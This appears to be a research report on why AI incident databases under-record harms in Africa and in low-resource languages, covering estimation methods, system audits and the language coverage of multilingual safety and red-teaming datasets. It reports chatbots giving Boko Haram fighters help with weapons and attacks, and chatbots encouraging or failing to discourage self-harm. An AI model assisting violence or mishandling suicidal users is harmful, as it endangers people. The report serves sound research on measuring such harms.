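Good figures for exposure are scarce because analysts rarely know how many people use a given AI system or how many decisions it makes. Mengesha and colleagues note that for most types of AI harm, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public. Use is probably lower in Africa than in rich countries. New America's *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026), for example, is about what holds back or promotes AI adoption in the Global South. A proper comparison requires Africa's share of exposure, and without a good figure for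 it, the table below uses four possible values. A result of 1 means a database has as many African entries as Africa's exposure would predict.

| Africa's assumed share of world exposure to AI | Result for AIM (1.3% of entries) | Result for the AIID (4.2% of entries) |
|---|---|---|
| 18%, the same as its share of population | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 9% | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 4.2% | 0.31 | 1 |
| 1.3% | 1 | 3.2 |

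The gap in the AIID disappears if Africans are exposed to AI at about a fifth of the rate of people elsewhere. For AIM, the rate would have to be about one seventeenth. No single rate removes both gaps, so low use cannot fully explain both. If Africans made up 4.2% of people exposed to AI, for instance, the AIID would have the expected share of African entries, but AIM would still have less than a third of the African entries expected.

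The right measure of exposure also depends on the harm. For bad advice from a chatbot, the number of chatbot users is a sensible denominator. It makes less sense for one of the African cases in the hand count, in which AI-generated videos impersonated Ghana's president, John Mahama, to ask people for money and personal data. Someone can fall for such a video without ever using an AI system. Applicants for South Africa's relief grant did not choose to use AI either. Iradukunda adds that attackers elsewhere could use AI against targets in Africa. A count of African AI users would leave out many people at risk from these harms, and so make the gap in the record look smaller than it is.

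She calls the gap "structural" rather than a failure of the databases. The databases depend on public reports, and the monitoring of AI harms in Africa is still severely underdeveloped, so many harms never become public. As evidence, she points out that most of the recorded African incidents are deepfakes, scams and other information-related harms, which are comparatively easy to discover. Harms that are diffuse or occur inside less visible institutions are probably going unreported.

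This is plausible, but the mix of harms is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Scams and political manipulation are prominent everywhere in the AIID. They accounted for 52 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 (35%), and fake sexual images and other synthetic media accounted for more. Only eight incidents involved public-sector power and automated decisions by institutions. African organisations may also use AI less for credit scoring or hiring, which would mean fewer such harms to report. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many institutions in each region use such systems.

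Iradukunda may also somewhat understate the databases' role in the gap. The Kosovo cases were public but missing from the databases, and there is no reason to think that Kosovo is unique. Some of Africa's shortfall could also be public cases that the databases missed, which editors can add without waiting for better courts or newsrooms. Lower AI use probably explains another part. The available figures do not show how large either part is, or how many African harms never became public.

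### Growth in reported incidents

All these shares come from databases that are growing quickly, which makes comparisons over time difficult. AIM listed about 14,276 incidents and hazards in April 2026 and about 18,935 on 10 November. That is an increase of a third in seven months, or around 22 entries a day. (The OECD's description of its method gives two different daily averages, about 10 and about 30.)

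AIM's total grew more slowly than this pace implies. It had 12,883 entries at the end of August 2024 and rose by only about 1,400 in the next 19 months, when even 10 a day would have added nearly 6,000. The OECD was reclassifying older entries during this period and probably removed or merged many of them. Comparing totals from before and after this change of method therefore does not measure the growth in reported incidents, and the reclassification could also explain a change in any country's share.

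The OECD also measures incidents as a share of all AI news. According to AIM's front page, incidents seem to be getting more media attention, but their share of AI news has fallen. This does not mean that AI has become safer, because AI news also includes product launches, investments and share prices, which have little to do with how many people a system harmed. If the number of incidents rose by half while AI news of every kind doubled, the share would fall by a quarter.

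An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, applies the same kind of proportional measure to types of harm. It sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds that some themes' shares of coverage rose, some fell, and others came and went. Shares add up to 100%, so a theme's share can fall simply because journalists are writing more about another theme.

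A country's share also depends on how much is reported elsewhere. If American newspapers covered twice as many chatbot lawsuits next year, Africa's share of AIM would fall even if nothing had changed in Africa. The AIID's growth is also hard to interpret. It added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that, but the Kosovo search accounts for more than a third of the last increase.

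## Estimating the harms that the databases miss

To estimate how many harms an incident database misses, researchers need to compare it with cases found without relying on news reports. Audits of AI systems and field interviews have both supplied a few such cases.

### Audits of systems in use

Auditors can examine a system's data, decisions or effects whether or not anyone has complained about it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than twenty published audits of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia over the past decade, or roughly ten to fifteen on the strictest definition. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms, and no comparable inventory exists for the other regions.

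Both numbers are rough. The paper describes about ten cases, but two are unpublished and three of them examined commercial face or speech recognition in India rather than a public system. The total would exceed thirty if it included lighter assessments by GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, and by Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the paper. Little is known about which of the 234 algorithms are still running. Galdon Clavell is also president of an international association of algorithmic auditors, so she has an interest in showing that the world needs more audits. Even thirty would be very few, though, and the team found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean.

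Lack of access explains some of this. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but could not get access and published its methods and human-rights findings instead. In Buenos Aires, examining a facial recognition system for finding fugitives required a court order. The examination showed that the system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

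Research on online platforms shows a similar imbalance. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024) reviewed 176 papers on these platforms and found a disproportionate focus on Western Europe and North America, with an emphasis on English-language data. Access cannot explain this imbalance, because academics can study the platforms from anywhere.

*Open Veins* describes an audit that the institutions behind it never published. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a national system that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. Every month, the system gives local childhood offices in pilot areas a list of the 5% of children with the highest estimated risk. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that four faults recur across their work, but they document all four only in this case.

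The model estimated whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, but officials presented the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated, and users understood it that way. The developers chose programme entry as the target because the model could predict it best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, sometimes because the agency never hears of them. The model therefore identified children who resembled the agency's past cases, with the same gaps in coverage.

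Its headline accuracy was also misleading. The developers reported an AUC of 0.94, but at the threshold that triggered alerts the model caught only 73% of the children who were later separated. Separation is rare, affecting about three children in 1,000. This rarity does not itself inflate the AUC, contrary to what Galdon Clavell and Magaard say, because the AUC measures how often the model scores a random separated child above a random other child, however many there are of each. Rarity does affect how many alerts are correct. If these rates held for all 3.9 million children, the system would flag 195,000 of them, and about 8,500 of those, or one in 23, would be separated. About 3,200 separated children would get no alert.

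The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information about their parents, although its developers had excluded both groups from training and testing.

Finally, leaving a sensitive characteristic out of the data did not remove differences between groups. The developers had excluded indigenous status, yet indigenous children still received higher scores. Scores also rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, which is why Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the system worked as a detector of poverty. (A higher score is not proof of error, since the real risks may differ between groups. But without recording who is indigenous, nobody operating the system could check.)

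The only full audit that a funder published concerns Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) published the audit in Portuguese as *Robot Laura Auditoria Algoritmica*. The auditors interviewed developers and nursing teams to decide which biases to look for, then measured them in the system's results.

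The study used 2,874 records from one hospital, supplied by the developer. By design, the model predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, so that it would miss few patients in danger. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the alerts for men were correct, compared with 39% of those for women. The system also missed danger disproportionately often in women of that age. Deaths among patients this young are presumably rare, so these percentages may be based on few people.

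### Whether the databases held the audited cases

At least one of the audited systems is in the AI Incident Database (AIID). *Incident 188* concerns an algorithm for predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires studied the published method and found serious errors, including contaminated training data. The database also includes the laboratory's critique, as *Report 1782*. Technical evidence from outside the English-speaking world can therefore reach the database when somebody publishes it.

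A web search finds no entry for Robot Laura in the AIID or AIAAIC, which is weak evidence that neither has one. The AIID does have an entry for a much smaller hospital case in the United States (*Incident 1374*). A nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described a sepsis alert that prompted potentially inappropriate fluids for one dialysis patient, and a clinician intervened.

The AIID's rules would produce much of this contrast regardless of geography. The Nevada case is a single event in which a patient was nearly harmed. The Brazilian audit found a difference in error rates without tracing it to particular patients, and the AIID's editors would normally file that as an issue, not an incident. Translating the audit from Portuguese would not change that classification. Nobody outside the audit can check whether the child-welfare system has an entry, because confidentiality prevents Eticas from naming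 the country.

Audits show that AI systems can have serious faults that never appear in incident databases. But audits are a poor basis for estimating how many people those faults harmed, because they usually measure errors rather than what happened to people afterwards. The audited systems are also not a random sample, since someone chose to pay for each audit or had a reason to fight for access.

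### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study of how Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria, uses AI. The study drew on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members said that both main factions had used widely available chatbots for help with weapons and with planning and reviewing attacks, and had set up specialist units to do so. Earlier evidence, largely from jihadists' online posts, had suggested that they were slow to adopt AI and used it mostly for propaganda.

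The interviews produced evidence that no search of existing news could have found, but they have limits. They mainly cover 2023 and 2024, according to *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP report published by eNCA, and former members may misremember or exaggerate. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

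Both databases now include something about it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) describes one attack, in which fighters reportedly used a chatbot's advice to get motorcycles across the trenches around a Nigerian military base. Eighteen fighters reportedly died during practice. The editors created the entry on 6 August 2026 and provisionally dated the attack to 25 November 2024, because a Nigerian news report from that time describes a similar assault, though it does not mention AI. If the editors have matched the right attack, the press covered it at once, but the database did not record its connection with AI until about twenty months later.

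This was the only incident on the AI Incident Database's *Boko Haram* page in August 2026, although the former members described a practice that went on for years. The OECD's monitor, AIM, covers the practice more generally in *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026). It gives the date as 11 July 2026, when the press began covering the study. Its AI-generated summary says that chatbots "directly improved" the group's capabilities, which is a stronger claim than the study makes.

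A chart of incidents by year would therefore place the same evidence in 2024 if it used the AIID and in 2026 if it used AIM. Before one researcher went to Nigeria and asked, both charts would probably have shown none of this evidence.

### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

Capture–recapture is a method for estimating how many cases are missing from every list. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If 40% of the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably took about 40% of the fish in the lake.

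Two incident databases can stand in for the two catches. Suppose the first holds n₁ incidents, the second holds n₂, and m are in both. The share of the second database that is also in the first, m/n₂, is an estimate of how much of the total N the first one has captured, n₁/N. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one database has 200 incidents, the other has 150, and 60 are in both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60 = 500. Together the databases have 290 different incidents, so 210 would be missing from both.

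This only works if an incident's presence in one database doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. Databases that draw on the same English-language news don't meet that condition, because a story that gets into one is more likely to get into the other. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the AIID and AIM probably share many of their sources.

In the invented example below, the databases still hold 200 and 150 incidents, but some incidents were well known and others obscure. Within each row, an incident's inclusion in one database is independent of its inclusion in the other.

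| | Harms that occurred | In database A | In database B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous stories in English | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Obscure stories in English | 400 | 110 | 60 | about 17 |
| Harms never reported in English | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 150 | about 98 |

The formula now gives 200 × 150 / 98, or about 306 harms. The English-language news contained 500, so the estimate is too low by more than a third even before counting the 1,500 harms in the third row. Those harms don't affect the estimate, because a harm with no chance of entering either database can't change any number in the formula. The result would still be 306 if the third row had 15,000 harms or none.

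Missed matches between the databases raise such an estimate, so it can't be treated as a safe minimum. If researchers comparing the original lists recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 500 to 750. Matches are easy to miss because AIM can split one event into several entries, and the Boko Haram case has different dates and a different scope in the two databases.

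Researchers in other fields use more elaborate versions of this method. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems and records which of them reported each incident. It groups the incidents, for example by time period or region, and estimates the number of unreported incidents and resulting deaths in each group. Grouping AI incidents by country would help with the problem in the table by stopping well-covered countries from dominating the result, but the counts would soon become too small for a reliable estimate. If one database had five incidents from a country and the other had three, one shared case would imply a total of 15, two would imply seven or eight, and none would make the formula divide by zero.

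In medicine, where the lists are better, the method has corrected a comparison between two groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) looked at amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded yearly rate was 0.57 cases per 100,000 among those deployed to the war and 0.38 among the others. After the researchers corrected for missing cases, the rates were 0.76 and 0.44. A larger share of cases had been missing among the deployed, so their extra risk was about 73%, not the 50% implied by the raw figures.

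A comparison of AI harms between countries could go wrong in the same way if one country's harms are less likely to be recorded. Correcting it would be much harder than for ALS, which has a medical diagnosis and named patients whom researchers can match across lists. Even for ALS, the six methods tested on the deployed personnel gave totals ranging from 40 to 53 cases.

AI researchers have begun to study the method for a narrower problem, incomplete logs of what AI agents did. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using the method on such logs, and uses only synthetic data. For incident databases, the most useful improvement would be a second list that does not come from the news, such as complaints to a local hotline. That list would still miss people who never complain, but it could include some whom no English-language newspaper mentions.

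### Measuring harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues ask whether one precisely defined kind of harm is becoming more or less common relative to people's exposure to it, rather than trying to estimate every missing harm.

An analyst first writes a "monitoring question" with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. Its form is "Among [subjects] that [have this opportunity], how many [risk events] per [period]?" The worked example covers conversations in which American users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question was in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, in 2024 and in 2025.

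The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues sort this evidence into four tiers:

| Tier | Evidence | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source, such as a crash register | Reads off the number |
| 2 | Several partial sources | Combines them into an estimate |
| 3 | No usable figures | Asks experts for a plausible range |
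| 4 | No expert agreement, or a range of more than a hundredfold | Abstains |

For the chatbot question, the incident databases were almost useless for measuring growth. An automated search of the AIID found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. But the estimated number of harms in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that described large numbers of users or chatbot personas rather than individual cases.

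Mengesha and colleagues therefore turned to other sources. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published figures on how often its models responded badly. Combining these with estimates of American chatbot use, Mengesha and colleagues calculated the following:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought this support | 4 million | 12 million |
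| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

Harm rose by two thirds, but exposure tripled, so the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. They call this pattern "mitigating". The other patterns are "escalating", where both risk and exposure grow; "concentrating", where fewer people are exposed but each faces a higher risk; and "receding", where neither is getting worse. After allowing for rough uncertainty in the inputs, they gave "mitigating" a probability of about 59%, "escalating" 10% and no clear answer 32%.

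These figures depend on the strong assumptions that users of every chatbot are like users of ChatGPT, and that one company's account of its own models applies to all chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and rate their confidence as medium.

Making the same estimate for Hausa speakers in Nigeria would require the number of Hausa conversations, the share of them about self-harm, and the quality of the answers in Hausa. Using OpenAI's overall percentages would mean assuming that the models respond as well in Hausa as in the languages that dominate those percentages, which is what a study of language gaps needs to test. An expert panel might give a range, but if its highest figure were more than 100 times its lowest, the analyst would have to abstain under this method.

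Abstaining matters because it keeps a lack of data from being mistaken for a lack of harm. A table of countries would list Nigeria as "unclassifiable", where a plain count of incidents might show zero. Abstaining also takes some discipline. The automated search is not supposed to report a trend if either year has fewer than three matching entries. The AIID had only two for 2024, yet Mengesha and colleagues still mention that its figures point in the same direction as their main estimate.

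The method is most reliable where governments already collect good records. For crashes involving self-driving vehicles in the United States, Mengesha and colleagues could use a federal register to which manufacturers must report. It listed 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 incidents per million miles to 5.4. They could not classify deepfake scams or AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, because attackers do not report their failed attempts. Deepfakes and scams also dominate the African record.

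### False trends from wider coverage

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can be trusted more than totals when data are poor, because stable biases cancel out. If a database records a tenth of all harms in both years, its count doubles when harm doubles, even though it misses nine harms out of ten. Written out, the change in the count is:

entries in year 2 / entries in year 1 = (harms in year 2 × recording probability in year 2) / (harms in year 1 × recording probability in year 1)

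The two probabilities cancel only if they are equal. Mengesha and colleagues include this condition when they write "assuming a fixed measurement protocol", but any serious attempt to close the language gap changes the protocol.

Suppose 1,000 harms occur every year, half reported only in English and half only in Hausa. In the first year, a database searches only English news and records 10% of the English cases, or 50. In the second year, it records the same share of English cases but also searches Hausa news and records 6% of the Hausa cases, or 30. Its yearly count rises by 60%, from 50 to 80, although the number of harms has not changed. Someone who did not know about the new search might conclude that AI had become more dangerous for Hausa speakers.

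A change in sources can also make harms appear to fall when they haven't. In their study of cyberattacks, Mengesha and colleagues used reports by the telecoms company Verizon that listed 117 data breaches at large financial organisations in one year and 50 in the next. They attribute the drop to noise and to changes in which organisations supplied data to Verizon. Over the same period, recorded breaches in the financial sector as a whole rose from 927 to 1,300.

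The problem in the Hausa example is fairly easy to fix. The database can keep publishing a separate count from its original English sources, which would show 50 entries in both years. It can also run the new search on the previous year's Hausa news, which would raise the first year's count to 80, if the old articles are still available.

A false trend can also appear when the protocol stays the same. Suppose a database always records 10% of harms among English speakers and 1% among Hausa speakers.

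| | Harms among English speakers | Harms among Hausa speakers | All harms | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60 + 4 = 64 |
| Year 2 | 500 | 700 | 1,200 | 50 + 7 = 57 |

Harm rises by 20% and the number of entries falls by 11%. Neither recording probability has changed, but more of the harm happens where the database rarely finds it. The biases cancel within each language group but not in the combined total. This is a concern for global counts because African governments, companies and individuals are adopting more AI, as Iradukunda reports. If use grows fastest where recording is weakest, a worldwide trend could look reassuring while harm increases. Separate trends for each language or country would avoid the error, but many of them would again have too few entries to interpret.

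### What surveys can add

A population survey can find harms that never became news, because interviewers ask people directly. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for common harms, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent. They recommend both surveys and company data for harms too private or diffuse for anyone to report.

In an invented country with 40 million adults, interviewers question a random sample of 5,000. A hundred of them, or 2%, say they lost money in the past year to someone using a faked voice or video. That suggests about 800,000 victims, or roughly 640,000 to 960,000 allowing for sampling error. If an incident database had 20 such cases, it would have recorded about one in 40,000, a share that could not be calculated from the database alone.

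Surveys are much worse at finding rare harms. If a chatbot contributed to serious injury in one adult in 100,000, a sample of 5,000 would probably include no victims at all. Surveys can also miss harms in small language groups. A community that makes up 2% of adults would supply about 100 of the 5,000 interviews, and perhaps two fraud victims. Researchers can interview more people from that community, but they need interviewers who speak the language.

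The attribution filter also affects surveys, because victims may not know that AI was involved. It may be better to ask about things people can observe, such as whether an agency turned them down and whether it gave a reason. Researchers can then find out from the agency which decisions it automated. Official records can sometimes replace surveys. In India, the research group LibTech analysed tens of millions of wage payments under a rural employment scheme and broke down delays and rejections by caste, without relying on workers' complaints.

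In the long term, Galdon Clavell and Magaard want a record of how AI systems affect people's health, work and welfare. Their model is the Demographic and Health Surveys, which have produced comparable public health data in about 90 countries since 1984. For now, survey evidence is also geographically skewed. The three surveys that Mengesha and colleagues used as background on chatbots and health covered only Americans.

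### Why reweighting cannot fill an empty category

Surveys often include too many people from one group and too few from another. Statisticians correct for this by weighting each person's answers by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If Spanish speakers are half the population but only a fifth of the sample, each of their answers counts 2.5 times.

The same correction becomes unreliable when an incident database has very few records from one group. In a database of 1,000 records, with 990 in English and 10 in Swahili, each Swahili record needs a weight of 50 for the two languages to count equally. By a standard formula for the loss of precision, the weighted collection is only about as informative as 40 equally weighted records. One mistaken or unusual Swahili case would shift the overall result by five percentage points.

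Weighting fails if there are no Swahili records, because the weight would be a half divided by zero and there would be no records to apply it to. The child-welfare system had this problem with 16- and 17-year-olds. Its developers could have given more weight to 15-year-olds and assumed that older teenagers were similar, but they could not have tested that assumption with the training data. The gap was harder to see for migrant children, many of whom lacked a national identity number and so were probably underrepresented in the government's records. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that evaluators have to model such a missing population independently, and that communities' own experience can help fill the gap.

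An incident database can cover a group, such as a region, but have no entries for some types of harm within it. To match Africa's share of the world's population, each African entry in AIM would need a weight of about 14. This would make the African total much larger but leave the mix of harms unchanged. If none of the original entries concerned a credit-scoring model, the weighted total would still include none.

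## Which languages red-teaming datasets really cover

If a red-teaming dataset has no items in a category, weighting the existing items cannot fill the gap. The people who build the dataset can ask somebody to write new items, but more often they translate items from English, because one English set can be translated into any number of languages.

A multilingual dataset's list of languages does not show how the data in each language was produced. To find out, researchers have to examine the data in each language separately. Even within one dataset, languages can differ in how much data they have, which harms it includes, and who wrote and checked it.

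### From seed prompts to a published dataset

A typical dataset starts from seed prompts, which are harmful or sensitive requests. The developers translate these or create new ones based on them, review the results, label each item by type of harm, and publish the collection. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies and found many variations on this process, including manual translation, posts scraped from social media, and prompts generated by language models. Many studies relied entirely on automatic translation.

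*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is a test in ten African languages for guardian models, which screen a chatbot's conversations for unsafe content. Its seed queries came from a Google-led project in which 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers, wrote 8,091 queries in seven languages. UbuntuGuard used only a selection of the English queries, so it left out anything the experts had expressed only in another language.

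GPT-5 then wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should handle each query. Two other models wrote conversations in which the chatbot followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate put both into the African languages. The experts supplied the topics but wrote none of the African-language text. Each translated conversation kept the label from its English version, so the label would be wrong if the translation changed the meaning.

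An automatic scorer rated the translations in the test set, and four volunteers each reviewed 20 pairs of rules and conversations in Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba or Hausa. No native speaker reviewed the other languages.

Safety training can interfere with translation. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that the developers of SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English, switched from ChatGPT to Baidu Translate because ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe material and sometimes altered unsafe answers. They still dropped the whole category of sensitive topics, because answers to political questions differed systematically between the two languages. For another benchmark, LinguaSafe, rewriting by a language model and correction by people together cut the translation error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36%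 to 3% in Malay.

Multilingual testing in general relies heavily on translation. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 242 datasets for testing language models, most of them unrelated to safety. Of the single-language portions of these datasets, 56% were translated from English, 36% were native and 8% were partly adapted. Europe and East Asia depended most on translation, while sub-Saharan Africa had the highest share of native material.

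That last result is surprising, and it may partly reflect how the datasets were classified. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute it to datasets created from scratch for African languages, such as IrokoBench, but Mustafa and Wu rate IrokoBench as mostly translated. In any case, little of the African material concerns safety. Only about 25 slices in the whole collection test for safety or toxicity, nearly all in languages with plenty of data.

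### What happens to "little monkey" in Persian

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, describe how they created Aya Red-teaming, a set of harmful prompts in eight languages. Their instructions to the writers include a harmless-looking question from a mother who wants her "little monkey" to grow up healthy. "Monkey" is a pet name for a baby in some languages, including English, but it is very offensive in Persian. (Persian is not one of the eight languages.)

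Suppose that a team wants a Persian version of this question, which has the label "harmless" in an English dataset. The result could depend on the method:

| Method | What could happen to the question |
|---|---|
| Machine translation | Software uses the ordinary Persian word for a monkey. The question now contains an insult but is still labelled "harmless". |
| Human translation | The translator notices the problem and chooses a Persian pet name. The label is right again, but the question is still one that an English speaker thought of. |
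| Transcreation, in which a native speaker adapts an item to keep its purpose, not its wording | The writer changes the details until the question sounds like one a Persian-speaking mother would ask. The type of harm under test still comes from the English dataset. |
| Native writing | A Persian speaker starts without an English sentence, and may write an item in which "monkey" is the insult. |

Only the last method is likely to produce an item that tests whether a model recognises the insult. Translating it back into English could hide the problem again, because an English-speaking reviewer might see an affectionate mother and delete the item as harmless.

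Whether prompts were machine-translated or written by a native speaker does not determine their quality. Native speakers edited the machine-translated Hausa prompts in TukaBench, a test for African languages. LSR, a test of models in West African languages, has 14 Hausa prompts written by a native speaker, but no other Hausa speaker reviewed them.

### An audit of Hausa, Swahili and French

The most detailed study of individual slices is *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, which Chialuka Onuoha, Bright Sunu and Rashidat Sikiru published in August 2026. They chose Hausa, Swahili and French to represent languages with few, moderate and plentiful resources. They found seven slices in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French, from 20 datasets and one study that re-tested an existing set of prompts.

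For each slice, they filled in a form with 31 fields, including who wrote the items, the direction of any translation, the number of items, the harms covered, the annotators' backgrounds, the dialect and script, the licence, and whether anyone can download the data. They compared each dataset's paper with its online repository and, where possible, with the files themselves. The comparison also exposed mistakes in their early notes, which listed Hausa for a dataset that did not contain it.

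They then rated six kinds of gap:

| Kind of gap | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance: how far the items depend on translation or generated text | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Annotation: missing or low agreement between annotators | Mixed | Severe | Moderate |
| Access: data that are unreleased, restricted or unlicensed | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Harm coverage: types of harm with no native data | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
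| Reuse: the same material in several datasets | Mild | Severe | Mild |
| Measured quality: scores from one process applied to several languages | Policy text below the threshold | Above the threshold | No comparison available |

Onuoha and colleagues conclude that only the gaps in provenance and access clearly grow steadily from French to Swahili to Hausa, as every gap would if a shortage of resources explained them all. The ratings for harm coverage appear to follow the same pattern, but French and Swahili have native data for the same number of harm types.

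One person rated each slice. The team discussed the difficult cases but never measured how often two raters would agree, a weakness they criticise in other people's datasets. They found the datasets through citations and targeted searches, and think they probably missed some in Hausa or Swahili.

The number of datasets is debatable. The count includes NaijaOffens, a Hausa collection that its creators never released, although the audit also describes it as dropped. Without it there would be 19 datasets and 24 slices. Not everyone agrees that Swahili has moderate resources, either. Two of the studies in the audit classify it as low-resource because it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, but Uppadhyay and colleagues list it among the languages that appear most often in multilingual test datasets.

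### Harms with no native data

The audit's most worrying result concerns self-harm and sexual content, for which it found no native data in either Hausa or Swahili:

| Type of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Transcreated only | Native and translated |
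| Extremism | None | Partly native | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Transcreated only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

There was no self-harm data for Hausa. Where translated items exist for these two harms, they are likely to miss local euphemisms.

The gap might be smaller than it appears in the table. The African experts whose English queries went into UbuntuGuard also wrote queries in other languages, but the audit does not list their original collection as a dataset. If any of those queries were about self-harm and written in Hausa or Swahili, at least one empty cell in the table would be wrong.

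Red-teaming data exists for at least one small language, Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) describes 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian. Self-harm is the largest category, with 395 prompts, and another 200 cover sexual content. The prompts are all in Standard Albanian and do not systematically cover slang or the two main dialects, Gheg and Tosk. The English versions are unedited Google Translate output. Zaghouani and colleagues call the dataset publicly available but provide it only on request.

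In the audit, Swahili has native misinformation data, but French, which has far greater resources, has none. The Swahili data come from PolitiKweli, a collection of political tweets that researchers labelled in response to an election. Onuoha and colleagues attribute the difference to such local priorities. Most of the tweets mix Swahili and English, and only 211 of the 6,556 are entirely in Swahili. This may accurately reflect how these users write online, but the dataset is of little use for testing a model on Swahili alone.

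PolygloToxicityPrompts includes 25,000 French prompts taken from the web, but no person has labelled them for harm. The dataset relies on an automatic toxicity scorer instead.

Native data can also come from a narrow range of sources. All but one of the native Hausa and Swahili slices draw on Twitter (now X), whereas the French ones also include comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and other web text. None of the Hausa slices uses Ajami, the Arabic-based script some people use to write the language. The African datasets do better on mixed language, as four slices explicitly cover switching between Hausa or Swahili and English.

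A language can also have a serious safety test that covers none of the six types of harm in the table. For example, Kenya's AI safety institute contributed Swahili material to an international exercise on whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Someone who heard that a national institute had tested AI safety in Swahili might wrongly assume that the test had covered self-harm.

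### Translation quality in UbuntuGuard

UbuntuGuard's automatic scorer gave the Hausa versions of its policies an average of 66.37 out of 100, below the project's required 70, while the Swahili versions averaged 93.30. Conversations scored well in both languages (93.31 for Hausa and 96.99 for Swahili), so the problem was limited to the more formal policy text.

Onuoha and colleagues say that the project kept and released the weak Hausa material. This is only partly right. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded every test pair in which either the policy or the conversation scored below 70, as the results for six of their languages show:

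| Language | Country | Average policy score | Test pairs before filtering | Test pairs after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewe | Ghana | 95.33 | 345 | 345 |
| Akan | Ghana | 94.70 | 313 | 313 |
| Swahili | Kenya | 93.30 | 435 | 435 |
| Hausa | Nigeria | 66.37 | 468 | 278 |
| Yoruba | Nigeria | 54.32 | 317 | 144 |
| Igbo | Nigeria | 42.62 | 388 | 98 |

The filter removed 41% of the Hausa test pairs and 75% of the Igbo ones. But to save money, the team scored only the test set, so the 1,656 Hausa training entries probably still include many weak translations. The paper also describes a rule to exclude any language whose average score was below the threshold. The team excluded only Tumbuka, a language spoken in Malawi, although Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and several others were also below it.

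The comparison between Hausa and Swahili is less controlled than the audit suggests. Both languages went through the same process but apparently started from different texts, since the Hausa material was about Nigeria and the Swahili material was about Kenya. All three Nigerian languages scored badly and both Ghanaian ones scored very well, so something in the English source texts may have affected the results.

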